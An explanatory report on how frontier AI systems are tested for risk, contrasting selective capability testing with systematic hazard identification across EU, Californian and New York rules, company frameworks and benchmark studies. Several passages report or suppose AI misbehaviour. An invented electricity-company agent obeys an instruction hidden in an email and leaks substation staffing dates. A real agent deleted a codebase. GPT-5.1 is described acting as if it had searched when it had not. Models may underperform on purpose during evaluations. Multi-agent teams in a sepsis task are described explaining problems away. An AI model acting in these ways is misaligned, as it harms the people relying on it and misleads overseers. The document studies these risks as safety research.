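# Selective testing and systematic risk identification in the evaluation of frontier AI systems

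## What is the difference between selective testing and systematic risk identification?

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability, together with the tools, interfaces and safeguards around them. Developers test these systems before release, mostly for a short list of dangers they have chosen in advance, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and chemical manufacturing usually begin by searching the plant or aircraft for ways it could hurt people. They write down what they find, then decide what to test or calculate.

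Selective testing means evaluating a system only for dangers picked in advance, without a documented search for others. Systematic risk identification is a documented procedure that searches for ways a system could cause harm before anyone decides which of them to test or estimate. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) wrote that current methods often rely on selective testing and on undocumented assumptions about which risks to prioritize. They proposed adapting to AI the probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear engineers use to trace accident sequences and estimate their odds. "Selective testing" is a critics' term that few developers would apply to their own work, and how well it fits depends on what they do before testing begins.

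### The vocabulary of risk

A kitchen with a toddler in it can illustrate the basic terms. A pan of hot oil on the stove is a *hazard*, a source of potential harm. The *harm* is the damage itself, such as a burn. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so moving the pan to the back of the stove lowers the risk even though the oil is just as hot. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) multiplies the two into a single index, so a rare, severe accident can score the same as a frequent, minor one. A *risk pathway* is the chain of causes that leads from the hazard to the harm. For example, the phone rings, the cook leaves the room with the pan's handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, and the child pulls it.

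A *capability* is something a person or system can do, such as a toddler's ability to tip a pan on the stove. A *propensity* is something they tend to do, such as the toddler's habit of grabbing anything that dangles. An *affordance* is an opportunity to act that the setting provides, such as a stool beside the stove. Removing the stool lowers the risk a good deal, even though the child is just as strong and curious.

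The hazards of an AI system can be classed as capabilities, such as knowing how to exploit a software flaw, propensities, such as inventing facts, or affordances, such as permission to send email. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the makers of the most advanced models, treats all three as possible sources of risk, and its examples of affordances include access to critical infrastructure. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that many company safety policies concentrate on capabilities and propensities and cover affordances and the context of use less systematically.

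*Coverage* is the share of relevant risk pathways that an assessment has examined. If a child could get hurt in that kitchen in ten ways and the parents have thought about four, their coverage is 40%. The weakness of this definition is that it depends on knowing the total number of pathways, and nobody has a complete list for a kitchen, let alone for an AI system. Arguing that one assessment covers more than another is therefore easier than putting a percentage on either.

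Writers on AI use "hazard" in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm. The international standards that Ziosi and colleagues summarise treat events separately and reserve "hazard" for things with a harmful property of their own, such as high voltage. They class poor data or unclear authority to make decisions as a "risk source". The broader sense is more useful for AI because an AI system's permission to send email, for example, is harmless until something else goes wrong.

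### How developers test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, so it is quick to run and anyone can use it to compare models. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, contains questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity related to what an attacker might want to know. Benchmarks are one form of *capability evaluation*, which tests what a model can do, usually on set tasks. More elaborate forms start from a theory of what holds attackers back. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the leading developers, gives the example of experts who believe that novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill. The developer then tests whether the model can get a novice through the laboratory work.

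In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. They can change their approach as they learn, which a fixed question set does not allow. However, Bengio and colleagues note that the results vary with the team's members, their instructions and the tools the model can use.

A *human uplift study* measures how much a model changes people's performance on a task. One group attempts the task with the model and another with, for instance, only the internet, and researchers compare their success rates. If 30% of novices finish a simulated sequence with the model's help and 20% finish it without, the uplift is ten percentage points. All these tests depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability.

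A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A typical framework commits the company to tightening its security, restricting deployment and monitoring use in real time if a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Frameworks therefore largely determine which tests a company runs. Most of the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues reviewed focus on these weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and a minority add other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale.

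### Where a test sits in the process

Risk managers in other fields treat testing as one part of a longer sequence. Ziosi and colleagues divide that sequence into five stages, which they adapted from ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization:

1. Planning. The organisation sets the scope of the exercise and decides how much risk it will accept. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.
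2. Identification. Assessors look for sources of risk, the events these could lead to, the consequences, and the controls already in place. They usually record the results in a risk register.
3. Analysis. They gather evidence on each risk in the register and work out how likely and how severe it is.
4. Evaluation. They compare the result with the criteria from the planning stage and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
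5. Mitigation. If it is not, they reduce it until it is.

ISO 31000 itself calls the planning stage "establishing scope, context and criteria". Its last stage is the broader "treatment", which also includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it.

The word "evaluation" causes confusion because AI researchers use it for a test and risk managers use it for a judgement about whether a risk is tolerable. A capability evaluation belongs under risk analysis, where Ziosi and colleagues place it. The European Commission likewise has companies first identify risks and write scenarios for them, then analyse each risk, partly by testing the model.

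This order matters because someone must have a danger in mind before they can write a test's tasks, scoring rule and threshold. If a model failed every question in a biology test, for example, the developer would still learn nothing about what the model might do to a power grid.

Selective testing and systematic risk identification overlap. Bengio and colleagues count tests for dangerous capabilities as part of both identification and analysis. The European Commission allows for model evaluations at every stage of an assessment and wants some of them to be open-ended, so that testers can find unexpected behaviour. A red team with loose instructions may well find a hazard that nobody had listed. But it can only find hazards that appear in the setting where it works. A tester using a chat window, for example, will learn little about hazards in a maintenance depot.

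### An AI agent at an electricity company

Take an invented case. An electricity company gives an AI agent access to its email and its maintenance schedule. The agent reads messages from contractors, customers and staff, answers the routine ones, and books, moves or cancels repair jobs. It runs on a frontier model whose developer has already put it through a standard battery of dangerous-capability tests. Going by the practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, those tests would check:

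- whether the model can help people develop or deliver chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- whether it can automate sophisticated cyberattacks
- whether it can carry out AI research and development on its own
- at some developers, whether it can deceive people and undermine their control over it

Suppose the model stays below every threshold. Each of these things could still happen:

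1. A contractor writes that the inspection at "the north site" can wait. The company has two north sites. The agent postpones the wrong inspection, a worn transformer fails in a heatwave, and a care home loses power.
2. A manager tells the agent to cut overtime. It does this very well, by moving every job to the last permitted date. No single delay breaks a rule, but the first autumn storm brings down lines that crews would otherwise have repaired in June.
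3. An outsider hides an instruction in a message to the company's public address. The agent replies with the dates on which a substation will be unstaffed, and thieves strip it of copper.
4. The agent works without a mistake for eight months, and the dispatchers stop planning by hand. Then a storm knocks it offline. Nobody can put together a repair plan quickly any more, and thousands of households wait extra days for electricity.
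5. Neighbouring companies run agents on the same model. All of them pick the same mild weekend in April to take equipment out of service, and the region runs short of power.

The confusion over the two sites comes from what Wisakanto and colleagues call an incompetence-based hazard, where a system fails at something people want. The overtime case is a competence-based hazard, because the agent does harm by succeeding. They expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms and find them harder to assess, since nothing malfunctions. A battery that measures dangerous capabilities does not test resistance to hidden instructions, though a developer may test for that separately. In the dispatcher case, the agent makes no error, and questioning the model would not reveal the problem. The shared weekend is a version of a concern that Bengio and colleagues raise about many sectors relying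 on a few models, where one fault can spread to every application built on them.

The agent needs no unusual abilities to do any of this. Agents have already caused serious damage during ordinary work. In July 2025, one deleted a software company's entire codebase, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this incident in arguing for limits on what agents can access.

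*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* describes a systematic way to produce such a list. Assessors define where and how the system will operate, then go through every category and subcategory of hazard and consider how they might interact. They give each hazard a row in a table, with columns for its source, the event that triggers it, the people or agents involved, the assets exposed and the potential effects. For the two north sites, the source would be the agent's reading of free text, the trigger an ambiguous place name, the asset a transformer and the effect a power cut. The company could use that row to design a test, such as sending the agent a few hundred ambiguous messages and counting how often it asks which site the sender meant. For the dispatchers, the sensible check is a drill with the agent switched off for a day.

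### A difference of degree

The developer in this story could fairly reply that nobody designed its test battery to protect a maintenance schedule. The Frontier Model Forum describes these assessments as a check for high-severity harms, especially to national security, and a local power cut is far less severe than an engineered epidemic. The developer may not even know that a customer has connected its model to an electricity company's calendar. The electricity company does know, and is better placed to look for the risk. This division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody does look, but Ziosi and colleagues doubt that it works reliably at present. They found no standard way to list who depends on whom when one firm builds on another's model, which leaves blind spots where the firms' systems connect.

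According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers choose their tests through threat modelling, in which they and outside specialists pick the domains that matter most, write scenarios of how an attack might unfold, and build tests around them. This is already a kind of risk identification, narrow and quite deep. However, outsiders often cannot tell from the test results whether the developer considered a risk such as failures in the power supply and set it aside for a good reason, or never thought of it.

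Systematic procedures leave things out too. Wisakanto and colleagues say nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so their method samples the possibilities. They also accept that covering more means examining less deeply, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that lists of risk categories can give a misleading sense of completeness. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that a frontier system is safe, it is not yet clear which hazardous events assessors ought to identify. Assessors at the electricity company could fill in three hundred rows and still miss the weekend in April, because what happens then depends on what other companies' agents do.

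The two approaches differ in how widely assessors search for risks before choosing tests, and in whether they record what they considered and rejected. An assessment can combine them. Under the European Commission's chapter, companies that sign up always examine four named risks and also run a structured search for others.

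## Which risks must be assessed today, and how many do tests cover?

Four sets of rules and promises affect which risks a frontier developer assesses in December 2026. Only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commits developers to search for risks beyond a fixed list.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Named risks | Search for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Required of signatories |
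| California's SB 53 | In force | Very large harms that come about in one of three ways | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California's | Not required |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None reported | None reported |

### The EU's fixed list and open search

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code gives them a way to show that they do. The Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission can start enforcing them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of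 Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces.

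Under the European Commission's chapter, the search for risks has three steps:

1. The developer compiles a list of risks that the model might pose. It starts from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to draw on a long set of examples, which runs from major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure to loss of privacy and concentration of power. It also has to consider past incidents and near misses.
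2. It analyses each candidate. How fast could the harm arrive? Could anyone reverse it? Could it set off other harms? The developer also looks at where the risk would come from, with the help of a list of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other conditions of use.
3. It decides which candidates are systemic risks of this particular model.

The four specified risks are then added to the list, regardless of what the search found. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large, sophisticated attacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

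The search starts broad and is much narrower by the third step. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to frontier capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale from one firm to the next. The first list could easily include the case of the electricity companies whose AI agents all chose the same weekend in April to take equipment out of service. The chapter gives damage to infrastructure as an example and lists poor coordination with other AI systems as a propensity. But the agents did nothing that needed a frontier model, so a developer could reasonably remove the risk in step three. The independent experts who led the drafting might well agree. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

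### What signatories do with each risk

For each risk on the final list, the developer must test the model, gather information from outside the model, carry out risk modelling, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The chapter's glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways to a harm. Of these steps, it is the closest to what nuclear engineers do. The chapter doesn't prescribe a technique for it but requires it to be "state of the art", which the glossary places beyond best practice.

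The demands on testing are more detailed. Results must be valid both within the test and outside it, and they must be repeatable. Elicitation must match both the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the developer's scenarios and the tools the model will have in expected use. A chat-window test would not meet the tools requirement for a model that customers will connect to email and a calendar. The chapter gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the developer has searched for qualified ones and found none, or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed.

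The chapter requires open-ended testing in the analysis stage, when the developer is examining a risk it has already identified. Testers who explore what a model might do with a power grid are probably doing so because someone had already identified that risk. The chapter does allow results to inform later work, since developers may need to repeat steps of the analysis, and incidents after release feed into later assessments.

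The requirements are stricter for the four specified risks than for any that the open search adds. For each of the four, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers do not suit. This flexibility is sensible, because a capability score would be hard to devise for a risk such as dispatchers forgetting how to plan repairs. However, it gives the developer more freedom to decide when a risk from the open search is acceptable.

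Developers report their assessments to the Commission's AI Office and must produce records of their key decisions if the office asks. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks. A reader of a signatory's published documents therefore might not be able to tell whether it considered twelve risks or two hundred.

### California's three routes to catastrophe

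California's SB 53 works from a definition. In the copy of the law held by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

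- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Suppose the power shortage in April killed sixty people. The death toll would pass the threshold, but the law's definition would not cover the shortage because no agent built a weapon, committed anything like a listed crime or escaped anyone's control. The definition also would not cover a hundred small failures that each killed one person, because the harm has to come from a single incident.

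Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what they do when a model crosses one, and how they use outside assessors. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

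None of this requires a developer to look for catastrophic risks outside the law's definition. A developer's framework must describe how it approaches international standards, and one that adopted ISO 31000 would begin by searching for risks, but adopting it is voluntary. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. From 2027, a state department will recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of "frontier" models and developers, but its remit does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

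The advantage of a narrow definition is that a company can tell what it has to report and a regulator can tell whether it did. With an open duty to search for risks, the regulator would have to show that a company should have thought of something it missed. New York's experience suggests that governments care about this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

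New York's amended RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's main addition is an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. The office has broad power to make rules and could in principle ask for more detail on how developers identify risks.

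### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised them as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the message to companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

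These arrangements for checking a company's work could make its testing more reliable without making it broader. An auditor who checks a developer against its own policy will find out whether the developer ran the biology tests it promised. But if the policy doesn't require a search for other risks, the auditor has no grounds to report that the developer didn't do one.

### What company frameworks promise

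Much therefore depends on what companies write in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written for the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, grades the frameworks of 12 companies. It uses 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries.

Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. One researcher did the initial scoring for risk identification, and two others reviewed all the scores. The criteria have different weights and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these groups, for an average of 34%, the highest overall score. The median company scored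 18%.

The median score for risk identification, a group of criteria in three parts, was 16%. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, and Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored lowest with 7% each.

The first is how well the framework covers known risks. Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four domains, such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and most do not explain why they left others out. Cohere is a partial exception. It says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because research on them is too immature, a reason that critics can at least dispute.

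The second part is the search for unknown risks, on which every company scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, indicate that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues found no company that committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed.

The third is risk modelling, where Meta did best, with 41%, because its framework sets out concrete threat scenarios and the capabilities that would enable them. In one, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. No company published probability or severity scores for its scenarios.

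### How far to trust the scores

A score of 16% is a grade for a document, not the share of risks that companies cover. Companies may do more or less than their documents promise. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in research from 2022, but it could earn credit only for what its framework promised. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

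The grading also scores firm language such as "we will" higher than "we may consider", because outsiders can hold a company to a firm commitment. That makes sense for a study of accountability, but the scores may partly reflect legal caution. Under SB 53, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague even if the safety team does the work.

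Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational, and a company that copied the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion would still get only 47% on risk identification. The standard comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of this study. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

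Company rankings vary with what raters assess. AI Lab Watch, which considers a company's wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The rankings are therefore weak evidence. The near-zero scores for unknown risks are more convincing because all 12 frameworks have the same gap and a missing commitment is easy to verify.

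Some of the documents the study assessed are now out of date. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Seven of the 12 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have also made a new commitment to a structured search for risks by signing the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. SaferAI was grading something slightly different, mainly open-ended red teaming for new kinds of risk. Still, a company that scored 0% may now be doing a search that it describes only to the AI Office.

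### What 194,955 benchmark questions test

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by sorting 194,955 benchmark questions by which of the Code's capabilities and propensities they test. It used 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than the final Code.

They chose five benchmarks from those used in the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the total. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for false beliefs, CommonsenseQA for everyday reasoning and Big Bench Hard for a mixture of difficult tasks. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions that did not appear in the reports, to see whether it did better.

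There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers compared three models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It then labelled the full set, and a question could count under more than one heading.

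| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
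| Automating AI research | 0 |

The study is best known for finding zero coverage of some risks. Its classifier makes mistakes, but Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps in coverage are too large for these to matter much, and that seems right. An exam question about contract law does not show whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor.

The large numbers are less reliable than the zeros. Most of the questions counted as tests of hallucination come from MMLU, where the classifier included factual questions because a model might answer them wrongly. Prandi and colleagues point out that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. They add the categories together to estimate how well the benchmarks cover each of the Code's four specified risks, and get 88.2% for harmful manipulation. Nearly all of that comes from questions about facts and bias. The figure is a share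 of the questions in the pool, so we can learn little from it about how many ways of manipulating people have been tested.

### Why the zeros do not describe laboratories' own tests

The companies' reports included benchmarks much closer to the dangers in question. OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio's biology tests, which were not among the final six. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks, which they considered to have little direct relevance to safety. But programming skill matters a good deal for both cyberattacks and automated AI research. The gaps they found therefore depend on which six benchmarks they chose.

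All six benchmarks consist of questions with answers, and it is hard to test whether a model evades oversight by asking it a question. Testers would normally give the model a task, some tools and a supervisor it could try to evade, then watch what it does. One such test might take a model several hours and still count as a single item, while MMLU counts as 115,700. Counting questions therefore gives too little weight to the kind of testing most relevant to loss of control.

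Finally, the study covers only public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues excluded the confidential tests that companies commission from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, arguing that private tests do not help the public hold anyone to account. This is a fair point about accountability, but it does not support their stronger claim that developers are "flying blind". The test batteries that the Frontier Model Forum describes include automated AI research and sometimes deception, where the study found few or no questions.

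The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a developer could not show it had assessed loss of control by citing its scores on these six benchmarks, even though they contain thousands of questions.

### Public evidence in 2026

By September 2026, researchers had assembled a more relevant set of public tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. Their dashboard scores loss of control separately, with results from 25 for Mistral to 75 for Anthropic, where higher is safer. The zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* therefore applied only to the six benchmarks it covered, and some public tests of loss of control are now available.

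The dashboard also tests whether a model still scores well when the same request is presented differently. The model receives each item in its original form, then in four altered versions that keep the harmful request but change details such as its wording or framing. Another version puts the request inside a simulated workplace, with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to finish the task. The original version does not count towards the score, because a model may have seen it in training.

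Users can then either average the scores for all versions of an item or keep only the lowest, which is the worst case. A model that behaves well four times and badly once gets 80 on average and 0 in the worst case. Switching from the average to the worst case lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. The worst-case score is still informative about misuse, because an attacker who fails with one wording can try another.

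A slider adjusts for how capable the model is. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score out of 100 and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability, the result is:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

When *w* is 0, the score depends only on behaviour, so a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80. When *w* is 0.5, the same model gets about 57, and a less capable model that behaves identically scores higher. This reflects the idea that a bad tendency is more dangerous in a more capable model, though no evidence determines what *w* should be.

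Checks of the method gave decent results. The two language models that graded answers agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, with the weakest results for manipulation. In a survey of 21 readers, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

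Emmerson and colleagues mention two other public trackers that cover different parts of the problem. One, from the research organisation FAR.AI, focuses on how well models' safeguards withstand attack. The other, the Future of Life Institute's index, grades companies on their safety practices and governance. A company could do well on both without anyone having searched for new hazards.

Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is uneven and may miss some harms. They built the dashboard around the four specified risks, so it has no row for anything a developer might find through the Code's open search. For example, power companies would have to design their own test to find out whether their agents would all pick the same weekend for maintenance.

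## Why can a system pass its tests and still cause harm?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes four steps that safety testing of frontier models usually follows. Evaluators think of ways the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that are safer or simpler stand-ins for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do these tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or adds safeguards before releasing it. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it is unlikely to be dangerous.

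A system can pass its tests and still cause harm for at least eight reasons. Better tests would deal with some of them, but others come from dangers nobody thought to test for.

### The danger was never on the list

OpenAI found an example of an unlisted danger in its own model GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 releases they studied, and OpenAI was not tracking it when it appeared. The harm was minor, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for this behaviour in advance.

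Williams and colleagues found a way to catch calculator hacking without guessing what to look for. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then checked the replies for anything odd. Applied to GPT-5.1, this method would have revealed calculator hacking before release. The researchers call the evidence limited because it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

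How serious this problem is depends on who would cause the harm. For misuse, evaluators have to think of every route a malicious person would. Barnett and Thiergart consider this achievable with enough expert help, though difficult if the attacker is a government. A system acting on its own may find routes that no person would notice, and expertise about human attackers would then help much less.

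Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that people who assess nuclear plants and aircraft can clearly specify and bound the ways these fail. The possible failures of a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting have no such boundary, so testing against a short fixed list is riskier for AI than for a reactor.

### A failed task does not prove inability

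A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might complete it with different tools, different instructions or more computing power. How far its true ability exceeds that bound depends on elicitation, which is how well testers use such means to bring out what the model can do. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the research organisation METR found that on some tasks, better elicitation changed the results much more than switching to a different model version.

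Computing power has become a large part of the problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far bigger budgets than published tests usually allow, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, they allowed five million tokens per attempt, compared with the usual limit of about 64,000. They also let the models summarise earlier work when they ran out of room, and submit up to 999 answers.

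The bigger budgets substantially improved results on cyberattacks, advanced mathematics, command-line work and Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets than older ones. Testing with a fixed budget can therefore underestimate ability more with each generation, and a test that was adequate two years ago may now give a misleadingly low score.

Closing the gap takes many more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where this work was based, found that each doubling of the token budget in its cyber tests added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds four points, going from one million tokens to 16 million adds 16 points, but adding another 16 takes 256 million. Long tasks need the most tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually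 do* gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Serious attacks tend to be long, so they are often among the first tasks that a tight limit cuts off.

The size of this effect in cyber tests probably does not carry over to biology. In the cyber tests, the model got feedback from the software on whether an attempt had succeeded, so it could try again after a failure. Real hackers often get this feedback too, since a break-in either works or doesn't, but someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks to learn that a step failed. The Decoder reports that extra computing power helped most where agents could check their own work, and on a set of medical questions the models stopped improving within the usual budget.

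Testers also have to decide how much elicitation is enough. For misuse, they need to get at least as much out of the model as an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more access than the public has, for example to a version of the model without safety training. For a system acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the true limit of its ability, but the model might underperform on purpose, and nobody knows how to tell when testers are close to that limit.

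### Harm from combinations

Suppose assessors list 50 aspects of a system, such as its skills, its areas of knowledge and the tools it can use. Testing them one at a time takes 50 tests. Testing every pair takes 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 tests, and testing every triple takes 50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6 = 19,600. At one test a day, the pairs would take more than three years and the triples almost 54.

Nobody would want to run all of these tests, because most combinations are harmless. But some harms require several ordinary capabilities at once. The substation theft, for example, required an agent that could read messages from strangers, look up staffing dates and send email. Each is harmless alone, so testing them separately would have found nothing wrong.

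Agents can combine with each other as well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In one experiment, the job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two goals:

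- catch at least 95% of sepsis cases
- keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less

No agent could meet both the safety target and the cost target. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases a program caught. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 to reach 95%. Treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 cost $1,445 per patient, which was over the cost target. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

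In the team, one agent acted as project manager and split the work among eight programmers. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' did. The gap was largest with the most capable model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at 59 percentage points. It was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than five points with the two less capable models.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in human bystanders since the 1960s. A language model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often than single agents. They tended to stay within their own part of the job, and some explained the problem away or left it to another agent. Single agents scored 24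 points higher than teams on average across the five models. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to four points and was no longer statistically significant.

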